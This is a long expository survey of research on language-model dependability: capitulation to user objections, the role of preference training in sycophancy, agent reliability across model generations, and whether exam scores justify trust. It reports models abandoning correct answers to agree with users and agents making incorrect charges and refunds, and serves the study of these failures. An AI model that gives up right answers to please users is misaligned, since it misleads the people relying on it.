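Sonnet 4.6 checked its work more often when the user objected. Written calculation appeared in 15% of its second replies when there was no objection, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Under those four, roughly 85% to 94% of the replies with calculation ended on the correct side. When the user claimed to be certain, only 43% of replies contained calculation, but most changes of answer were still towards the correct one.

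When the user stated an opinion, Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, which is worse than simply deferring to the user. When it replied to the opinion without showing any calculation, it switched sides 98% of the time. In one such case, it had correctly said that x was smaller than 93.5 after 54 rounds, although it had arrived at 93 and the true value was 87. When the user said "larger", it said it would recalculate carefully, showed no calculation, and answered 94. Haiku became more accurate when the user asked only "Are you sure?", so its accuracy can rise or fall depending on how the user objects.

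A model is less likely to give up an answer when its earlier turn shows the working, even if the working is flawed. When the researchers put a full correct derivation into Sonnet 4.6's earlier turn, objections lowered the rate of right answers by 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the turn gave just the value and verdict. A derivation with one planted error also made Sonnet more likely to keep the resulting wrong answer. Sonnet still corrected the flawed derivation in 57% of its replies to one challenge and 38% to another, but abandoned the sound one in only 6% and 4%. The benefit of sound working was less clear when the researchers repeated the test on new versions of the program.

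The models that held best on the moral accounts are missing from this comparison. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tracked the counters too accurately to have enough uncertain cases, and the team didn't run Astra on the arithmetic. So the study shows that one mid-sized model can use an objection well and another can't, but not whether the strongest models can.

### Room to think again

The effect of an objection also depends on how long a reply the model may write. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each model had to answer immediately. Lee then objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let the model reply freely up to a set number of tokens, and read off its final answer.

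| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
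| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

Longer replies mainly added corrections. A test that cuts replies short would therefore miss most of them, while recording nearly the same amount of capitulation for most of these models.

If a is the accuracy before the objection, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then

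change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Objecting to every answer raises a model's accuracy only if its starting accuracy is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of its wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of its right answers it abandons. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo-2 7B corrected 36.8% of its wrong answers and abandoned 12.8% of its right ones, so its break-even point was 74.2%. It started at 76.6% and lost about a point, although a loss that small could be chance. A model that is right 95% of the time gains only if c is more than 19 times k, so even a small tendency to abandon right answers can lower its accuracy overall.

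Some of the improvement that Lee attributes to the objection may have come from the extra reasoning. The models gave their first answers without any reasoning, and Lee had no condition in which they wrote a long reply without an objection. The objection followed every answer, right or wrong, so it gave the models no information about which answers to change. A neutral request to think the question through might have raised accuracy as much, with fewer capitulations.

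More time to think helps a model only if reasoning can produce the answer, as it can for a sum but not for a composer's name the model never learned. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked open models short factual questions and separated the effect of an objection from the effect of any answer the user supplied. Telling a model that it was wrong unsettled its right answers but rarely corrected its wrong ones. Supplying the right answer fixed many wrong ones, and supplying a plausible wrong answer made many right ones wrong. Qwen2.5-7B still got 81 trivia questions wrong after a second request. Further requests corrected two of them, a fresh chat corrected none, and stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing.

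### Two biases at once

The same model may hold to its answer too firmly in one exchange and abandon it too readily in another. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) traced this to two separate biases. The study focused on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B and also tested GPT-4o and a preview of o1. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

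The researchers asked the model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it advice supposedly from another language model, along with that adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. They invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. Because they stated its accuracy, they could calculate the rational response exactly. If the model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 56%; if the adviser agrees, it should rise to 88%. The rational drop (19 points) is larger than the rational gain (13 points), so the researchers compared each change in confidence with the rational one instead of comparing drops with gains.

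The second prompt showed the model its own first answer in half the trials and hid it in the other half. Gemma changed its mind 13.1% of the time when it could see the answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When it could see the answer and received no contrary advice, it never changed its mind. Some of the switching in the hidden trials was random variation, but seeing the answer adds little to what the model could work out from the question, so most of the difference looks like attachment to an earlier choice. The second bias pushed the models toward changing their answers. Compared with the rational calculation, they gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them and less to advice that agreed.

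The experiment tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the objections came from a machine with a stated accuracy, so the setup wasn't much like a conversation with an irritated customer. It still shows why a low flip rate is poor evidence of good judgement, since a model may rarely change its answers either because it weighs objections sensibly or because it keeps its first answer regardless.

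### Does preference training cause yielding?

Developers build a chatbot in stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model that can only continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations, and preference training moves it towards the kinds of answer that judges choose when they compare pairs. Many writers blame the last stage, because judges like to hear that they are right. Sharma's team found that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) builds a theory on this, in which a bias in the comparisons passes into the learned reward and training then amplifies it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training.)

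The theory is plausible, and testing it means measuring a model after every stage. That requires developers to publish the intermediate versions, so the evidence comes from open models.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three sycophancy tests to compare models before and after preference training, in three model families of 3 to 8 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

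The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of preference training. On a test of agreement with the user's opinions, where a neutral model would score 50%, Tülu 3 scored 72.1% as a base model, 84.8% after fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training, so the last step supplied over a third of the total rise. Yang's team also found that the preferred answers in the training data leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones in all three families. Much of the fine-tuning data came from frontier models that had themselves undergone preference training, which may therefore have had an influence at the fine-tuning stage too.

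Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. A claim placed in the question influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. A bare objection after the model had answered had much less effect on base models, which mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave way more often than its base model. In the two families with published intermediate versions, this increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then made capitulation more frequent in one family and less frequent in the other.

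The same study shows that a model can flip less often because it is more confident, even if a user's claim influences it as much as before. It measured how far ahead a model's chosen answer was in log-odds and how much of that lead a user's claim removed. As in the odds calculation, the answer flips only if the claim removes the whole lead. Further training left the weight of a claim in the question roughly unchanged in some model families and increased it in others, but it made the leads two to twenty times as large. The trained models flipped less, and both their right and wrong answers became harder to change.

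When the user suggested a wrong option, for example by replying "I think the answer is B", most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers, those with a large lead over the other options, almost as readily as loosely held ones. OLMo-2 gave up even its firmest answers every time. A rational answerer would give those up much less often. Qwen2.5 was the exception, giving up about a quarter of its firmest answers and nearly all of its loosest.

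*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), a much larger survey, contradicts part of this. The researchers tested 741 versions of models from 30 lineages, writing the model's first verdict themselves and then objecting to it. In most lineages, the models already yielded to objections before post-training, which then made them yield more or less. In OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, the rise came late in pretraining, when its developers introduced data containing instructions. The opposing opinion's effect on the chance of a changed verdict rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps. In Apertus, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning.

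Several differences could explain the conflict. Huang and Cai wrote the models' verdicts on moral accounts for them, and a model may defend such an answer less firmly than its own. Some modern "base" models were also trained on a lot of dialogue. Base models are erratic, too. At one early point, OLMo 3 changed 46% of its verdicts after a neutral remark. Huang and Cai subtracted this background rate, but Yang's pushback test had no such control, which may be why its base models seemed to give in more than the finished chatbots.

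These studies suggest that preference training is not the only cause of yielding, since open models yield before they reach that stage. Preference training does contribute, but its effect is inconsistent and can increase yielding in one training recipe and reduce it in another. The studies can't show how yielding arose in the closed models that most people use.

Which questions a model yields on depends more on its later training than on its base model. Huang and Cai measured how much each model shifted on every question, then tried to predict the finished model's pattern from earlier versions. The same model's version after preference training predicted most of it. Another model built from the same base predicted far less, and the base itself predicted almost nothing. An auditor who has found one chatbot's weak points therefore can't assume that another chatbot built from the same base shares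 them.

### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy, training models to stand firm, can also make them ignore good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When a model had answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it had answered incorrectly, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. Llama 3.1 abandoned 70.5% of its right answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones.

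The team then trained each model on examples of keeping a correct answer under pressure. On a fact-checking set, this reduced Llama 3.1's yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the model's use of the reference notes by 53.7 points. Three of the four models yielded less on all four sets after training. In nine of those twelve cases, some measure of justified updating also fell, though three of the nine drops were no more than 3 points. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had yielded least before training and yielded more on every set afterward.

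Training on both skills together worked better, improving both on nine of the 16 combinations of model and question set. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 yielded 46.9 points less and used the notes at least 13 points more. So the trade-off isn't inevitable, but a developer who tests only for yielding won't notice if the model gets worse at using the notes.

Adjusting a model's internal activity has the same drawback. When Lee pushed Qwen3-4B towards keeping its answers, capitulation fell from 6.1% to zero, but corrections also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. Instructing the same model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a change to preference training that would stop it from increasing agreement with the user, while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would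 produce. The change would not reduce yielding that was present before preference training.

Users' objections work better when they contain evidence than when they contain only doubt or a rival answer. In Tran's tests, a retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent trivia errors, while one that lacked it corrected at most 12%. Ma's team found that models used a reference note less often when the user presented it as a personal opinion. A model's agreement with an answer the user has named is weak support for that answer, because many of these models would have agreed with a wrong one too.

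Yao and colleagues say a good recipe would produce a model that keeps a firmly held answer when the user objects without giving a reason, trusts a credible source more than a discredited one, and changes its answer more readily the less sure it was. Each behavior appeared in at least one of their 13 versions, but no version showed all three. The team saw no evident reason why one model couldn't.

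## Whether dependability rises with average accuracy

Many of the failures described so far come from small or older models, so one might expect them to fade as models become more accurate. To some extent they have to. If a model's average accuracy on a test is a, then its average pass^k, the chance of answering an item correctly on all k attempts, must lie between two limits:

a^k ≤ average pass^k ≤ a

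A model is at the lower limit if it has the same success probability on every item, like candidate C, and at the upper limit if it always gets the same items right, like candidates A and B.

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible pass^4 | Highest possible pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13.0% | 60% |
| 75% | 31.6% | 75% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 90% |
| 98% | 92.2% | 98% |

An average accuracy of 98% tightly limits how a model can do on repeated attempts, but an accuracy of 60% limits it very little. Rabanser and colleagues similarly accept that capable models will be reliable when their accuracy is near perfect, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests. The limits on repeated attempts also don't apply when a question is reworded or a user objects to an answer.

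### Fifteen agents over 24 months

Rabanser's group measured whether reliability had kept pace with accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a preprint of February 2026 that they later extended. They split reliability into four dimensions, which they measured with twelve metrics:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task reach the same result, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
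- Robustness is how much of an agent's accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it breaks one.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average.

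They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

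Each agent attempted each task five times. Outcome consistency is the (2p − 1)² measure described earlier, where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one or four succeed, and 0.04 if two or three succeed.

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA over 24 months, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. One suggested explanation is that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behavior easier, whereas GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways.

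Safety and calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, improved noticeably, but outcome consistency stayed low. Some agents also remained poor at telling which of their attempts had failed, and on GAIA this ability stagnated or got worse in some of the newest models. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this ability. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user decide which results to check.

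### Why a better agent can be less consistent

Larger models scored higher on overall reliability, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so it varies more from run to run.

There may also be a simpler cause. Suppose a small agent always succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 60. A larger agent also always succeeds on the 40, but succeeds half the time on the other 60. Accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, while outcome consistency, calculated from five attempts, falls on average from 1 to 0.52. Yet the larger agent is at least as likely to succeed on each task, and its pass^5 is slightly higher, at 41.9% against 40%. Consistency falls only because the larger agent sometimes succeeds on tasks that the small agent always fails. The team noticed something like this on GAIA, where some models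 were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

A better agent can therefore have low consistency without having become less dependable. But a user who has seen it succeed once can infer less from that success, which matters when deciding whether to leave it unsupervised.

Temperature settings may also have made newer models look less consistent. The team set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which don't allow this and ran at their developers' default settings. The comparison over time may therefore be between some older models with little randomness and newer ones with more. The effect can't be overwhelming, since reasoning models were still more reliable overall than the others, though they were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

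### Problems with a single reliability score

Part of the overall score rises with accuracy because of how it is calculated. The predictability part is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and its result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and always states 60% scores 0.76, and one that succeeds on 90% and always states 90% scores 0.91, although neither agent's stated confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. The predictability part therefore favours more accurate agents, but the consistency part can penalise them, so the size of the overall gain is hard to interpret.

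The robustness part divides accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the original ones and caps the result at 1. Faghih's team found that gains and losses from rewording largely cancel in the average, so an agent could score close to 1 while succeeding on different tasks in each wording.

A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews, objected to the equal weights because a bank would care far more about rule-breaking than about uneven running costs. The reviewer also asked whether some of the twelve metrics might measure the same thing. But *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that variation between runs in an agent's number of steps was only weakly correlated with variation in its commands (0.14), and not positively correlated with variation in its finished code. Averaging such measures doesn't count one property twice, but it can hide the fact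 that an agent is steady in one respect and erratic in another.

The τ-bench results are also limited because they cover only 26 tasks, so each task is worth nearly 4 points of accuracy. The finding that reliability lagged behind accuracy is based on the general pattern across 15 models, which is stronger evidence than a comparison between any two of them.

### Steady errors and varying errors

Another approach is to look at what kind of errors remain as models improve. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split errors into bias, the steady part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. They wanted to know whether very capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, but the split applies just as well to exam questions.

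In its simplest form, which the team applied to the automatic tests in coding tasks, each attempt scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model is wrong on a share w of its attempts at an item, then:

steady part = w²

varying part = w(1 − w)

total error = w² + w(1 − w) = w

Their measure, error-incoherence, is the varying part summed over all items, divided by the total error:

error-incoherence = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

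Error-incoherence is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and approaches 1 if its mistakes are rare accidents. Candidates A and B each fail ten items every time, so w = 1 on those items and their error-incoherence is 0. C has w = 0.1 on every item, so its error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9. The measure therefore separates C from the other two, though all three have the same accuracy.

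Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. A model's errors were more incoherent on the questions it reasoned about longest. In coding tasks, they were also more incoherent when the model took more actions.

The effect of model size depended on difficulty. On easy questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the team describe the rise as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew larger, steady error fell much faster than varying error.

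### What happens to the ratio as accuracy rises

A higher ratio doesn't mean that a model varies more. For a single item, the simple formula reduces to 1 − w, which is just the model's success probability, so an item the model usually gets right counts as more incoherent than one it usually gets wrong. Two invented models with 100 items each show what this does to a whole test:

| Model | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong | Accuracy | Error-incoherence | pass^4 |
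|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60% | 0.125 | 51% |
| Newer | 85 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 0.25 | 86% |

The newer model gives inconsistent answers on half as many items and is far more dependable. But its error-incoherence is twice as high, because the errors it makes consistently have fallen even faster than those that vary between attempts.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that the version of the measure used for multiple-choice questions is more extreme. It averages answers on a logarithmic scale, so the average is almost identical to the most common answer. If that answer is right, nearly all the error counts as variation. When they ran invented results through the original team's code, a model that was right on eight of nine attempts scored 1.000, the maximum, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times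 and the right one once scored 0.125.

Graham and colleagues then measured answers from three families of open models in four other ways, using the hardest fifth of MMLU. They calculated how widely the answers were spread, how often two attempts disagreed, how often an attempt differed from the most common answer, and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. All four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest, both on these questions and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Only the last measure takes account of the correct answer, and it is the closest to dependability.

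The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hägele and colleagues say they care mainly about what the errors look like, not how frequent they are. A larger model can give inconsistent answers less often even if inconsistency accounts for a larger share of its remaining errors. The frequency of errors matters more to someone who has to rely on the answers, and it fell as models got larger.

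The finding about longer reasoning is harder to dismiss. If accuracy were driving the ratio, the ratio should have fallen on harder questions, but it rose. Hägele's team also split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, so it can't explain why the attempts with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence. Unusually long reasoning does seem to go with less predictable answers.

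### Results from the newest models

Earlier comparisons of successive models gave mixed results. Zhou's team found that larger models still made errors on the easiest items, while the jaggedness index fell from one of Google's Gemini models to a later one. The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from 2025, and the newest in the agent study date from mid-2026.

Graham and colleagues tested 16 chat models, including Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. They wrote 175 short questions with only one sensible reading, most of them about matters with an obvious answer or high stakes, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. They asked each question 20 times, and another model grouped the replies into positions that no single person could sincerely hold together. They measured the spread as

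H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of replies in each group and the logarithm is natural. H is 0 if all 20 replies are compatible and about 0.20 if one of them contradicts the other 19.

The 16 models averaged 0.06, roughly the score a model would get if one reply in 20 disagreed with the rest on about three questions in ten. Between 71% and 94% of questions produced no contradiction, depending on the model. So frontier models seldom contradict themselves when a question is clear, but the test was designed to catch only glaring contradictions. It also doesn't measure whether the consistent answers were accurate.

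The same study shows that accuracy can hold steady while consistency drops. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on answers that look harmless one by one but together match the biography of Adolf Hitler. The new model scored 95% on the school mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 94% for the original, but it gave contradictory answers considerably more often and sometimes identified the user as Hitler. In models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary material restored consistency. These models were deliberately distorted, so they don't show what happens in normal development, but they do show that a mathematics test can fail to detect a loss of consistency.

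Dependability and accuracy have risen together most clearly on easy questions. On Humanity's First Exam, the most accurate model also had the smallest gap between the share of question families it solved at least once and the share it solved every time.

Agents have also become better at following instructions about how to do a job. The benchmark *SkillForgeBench* (2026) plots agents' scores against their models' release dates. The score for following process rules rose by 2.17 percentage points a month, while the other two scores rose by 1.32 and 1.14 points. This fits the improvement in rule-following that Rabanser's team measured, and it shows one kind of reliability improving faster than results.

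Results on long tasks are less encouraging. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy at each step rose only moderately with model size (a correlation of 0.36 with the logarithm of size), and no model was perfect on any non-trivial task. If every step must succeed, and each does so 99% of the time, an agent completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step ones. The actual decline was steeper than constant accuracy would imply, because accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. An agent that becomes more accurate at each step may therefore seem no more dependable if people respond by giving it longer jobs.

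### More reasoning

Letting a model reason for longer usually raises its accuracy and can also make its answers steadier. In Hägele and colleagues' tests on GPQA, a larger reasoning allowance slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This is consistent with their finding about long reasoning, which concerned attempts that happened to run long under the same allowance. A larger allowance may let a model notice and correct its mistakes, whereas an attempt that runs unusually long may have gone wrong.

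The benefit is much smaller on pictures, which cause most of the remaining elementary errors, as Kelly and colleagues found.

### Voting over repeated attempts

A user can also ask the same question three times in separate conversations and take the answer that appears at least twice. If the attempts are independent and each is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

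The first term is the chance that all three answers are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. For p = 0.9, the total is 0.729 + 0.243, or 97.2%. The formula assumes that wrong answers always agree, as they must on a yes-or-no question. If they never agree, and the user picks at random when all three answers differ, the chance of getting the right answer becomes p + p²(1 − p).

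| One attempt | Best of three, wrong answers agree | Best of three, wrong answers all differ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 74.4% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 23.2% |

Voting hurts only on questions the model answers correctly less than half the time, and only if it tends to repeat the same mistake. Those are also the questions where a user most needs help. Suppose a model answers 80 yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and another 20 correctly 20% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers raises its average accuracy from 76% to 79.8% and makes it more consistent, but on the 20 harder questions it becomes more consistently wrong, and accuracy falls from 20% to 10.4%.

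Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities that o4-mini gave each answer option over up to 32 attempts at the same GPQA question. The part of the error that varied between attempts shrank in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while the part that stayed the same across attempts didn't change.

Using different models for the three attempts would help with steady errors if the models failed on different items. This benefit may shrink as models improve, since Hägele's team cite evidence that more capable models make more similar errors. Voting is also impractical for agents whose actions are hard to undo, because an agent that attempts a refund three times may pay the customer three times.

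A cautious user could ask a person to check every item on which the three answers differ. On yes-or-no questions, the user would send 27% of C's items for checking, and about 99.9% of the rest would be right. The checker would see none of B's ten mistakes, because B gives the same wrong answer all three times.

### Tools

Tools can remove whole classes of error. A model that can run code, for example, doesn't have to do long multiplication itself. But tools also create new opportunities for error, because the model has to choose the right tool, give it the right inputs and use the result correctly. A calculator will still produce the wrong refund if the model enters the wrong fare. In the agent study, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench for every model, even though the agents used software tools.

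Rabanser and colleagues made one tool call in five fail and found that most agents lost little accuracy. They describe this kind of robustness as close to its ceiling. But according to their outline of the test software, it retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten survives all three tries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would see an error on roughly 2% of its calls. Near-perfect scores on such a mild test are weak evidence of how agents would cope with a tool that stays down for hours or returns a plausible but wrong number.

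## The argument from exam accuracy to expert dependability

People who trust a model because it did well in an exam are relying on an argument that they seldom spell out:

1. The exam samples the tasks of the field.
2. Whoever solves the harder items also solves the easier ones.
3. An answer given once would be given again, in other words and under challenge.
4. So the remaining errors are few, and they fall where difficulty warns of them.

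The last line is the conclusion, and the others are its premises. Candidates A, B and C all score 90. A fails the ten hardest items at every sitting, which fits the argument. B misses easy items, which violates the second premise, and C's errors change from one sitting to the next, which violates the third. The conclusion is also useful only to someone who can tell how hard a task is, and even physicians were barely less confident on hard cases than on easy ones.

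### Why the argument works for people

Suppose an exam draws its 100 items at random from a large pool, and A, B and C would each get 90% of the whole pool right. Each then has the same 13% chance of scoring exactly 90. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two types of candidate after the exam are

P(A | 90) / P(B | 90) = P(A) / P(B) × P(90 | A) / P(90 | B)

The last ratio is 1, because the two chances are equal. An examiner who believed beforehand that candidates like A are 30 times as common as candidates like B should believe the same afterwards. She learns from the score that the candidate gets about 90% right, but her beliefs about which 90% come from what she already knew about people.

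Someone who infers from an exam score that a human expert is dependable also relies on what they know about people. Schools teach arithmetic before calculus, so a student who can do calculus has almost always learned arithmetic. In medicine and many other professions, trainees also work under supervision before they practise alone. Their seniors watch them handle routine cases, see how they treat the same problem the next time, and hear how they respond when a patient or colleague disagrees. This supervision tests two premises that the exam doesn't: that people who can solve hard problems can also solve easier ones, and that their answers are stable. These premises hold only roughly. Fingerprint examiners, for example, failed to repeat about a tenth of their correct matches.

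A model with the same score lacks this background. It learns largely from elementary and advanced text mixed together, and no senior colleague has watched it work for years. The examiner's odds of 30 to 1 describe people, so she has no reason to apply them to a model. She can get odds for models only by testing or using them.

### What an exam samples

Exam writers leave out tasks that every candidate can do. A medical exam doesn't ask candidates to read a clock on the ward wall, because the answers wouldn't distinguish between them. This does little harm when the candidates are people, but models can fail at such tasks, so an exam written for people may omit the ones on which a model most needs testing.

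Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, examined what popular benchmarks sample. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating questions from 0 to 5 or more on one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or the volume of work. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions, and the ratings they agreed on had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

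Most of the benchmarks required no spatial reasoning and no understanding of what other people think. Three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. A civil service exam meant to test logic also required considerable skill in most other areas, so a low score on it might have little to do with logic. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one. Both scores are correct, but a user can't predict from either one how the model will do on "reasoning" in general.

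An exam can also cover the right topics with questions that are too familiar. If a model's training data included similar questions, its score will overstate how well it handles new ones, so one of the 18 rubrics measures how unusual a question is.

Morris and colleagues suggest that later research compare the strengths and weaknesses that benchmarks reveal in a model with those its users experience. A large difference would mean either that users don't know how to get good results from the model or that the benchmarks don't represent the users' work.

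The sampling premise is most plausible when users ask questions like those on exams, as students often do. It is much less plausible when the hard part of a job is noticing what matters, as in the brand case where GPT-4 led some consultants to the wrong answer.

### From hard items to easy ones

The second premise is true only as a tendency. Models do better, on average, on items that people find easier, but even the strongest models still get some elementary questions wrong.

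People's expectations of a model follow a similar rule. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a model answer one question affects people's predictions of whether it will answer another correctly. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

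For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and used more of those. Given one pair that had changed people's expectations and one that hadn't, BERT identified the first 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's answer had been right.

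BERT also predicted that people would change their expectations more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would barely change people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would probably change them. That makes sense if people assume that whoever fails the easier question will fail the harder one.

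This assumption can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one also solves problems in multivariable calculus but, like the weaker one, fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Suppose a user has 40 questions in arithmetic and 30 in each kind of calculus. A user of the weaker model soon learns to give it only the arithmetic, and gets 40 right answers and no wrong ones. A user of the stronger model sees it solve a multivariable problem, gives it all 100 questions, and gets 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

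Real models produced similar surprises. Llama-2 70B worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, but failed an almost identical problem. Respondents who saw its correct answer to the first problem became more confident that the model would solve the second.

The researchers then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' results. If b is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, as estimated by BERT, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then each question earns

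credit = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The score is the total credit divided by the largest possible total. The weight α is higher for users who have more to lose from a wrong answer. With α = 1, a user relies on the model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with α = 99 they wait until they are 99% sure. The table shows four of the eight models:

| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 90% | User needs 99% |
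|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for the least cautious users and worst for the most cautious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes would be serious.

The reversal is small. Only 1.3 points separate the best score in the last column from the worst, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. They also depend almost entirely on the questions each model got wrong, however few there were, so GPT-4's low score doesn't mean that its users would receive more wrong answers. But the figures do imply that people gave GPT-4, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. The figure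 for the much weaker Alpaca was about the same, so people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes.

Respondents judged unnamed models after seeing only one answer, and the survey is now more than two years old. People who use chatbots every day may have learned to expect odd failures.

### Equal scores, unequal stability

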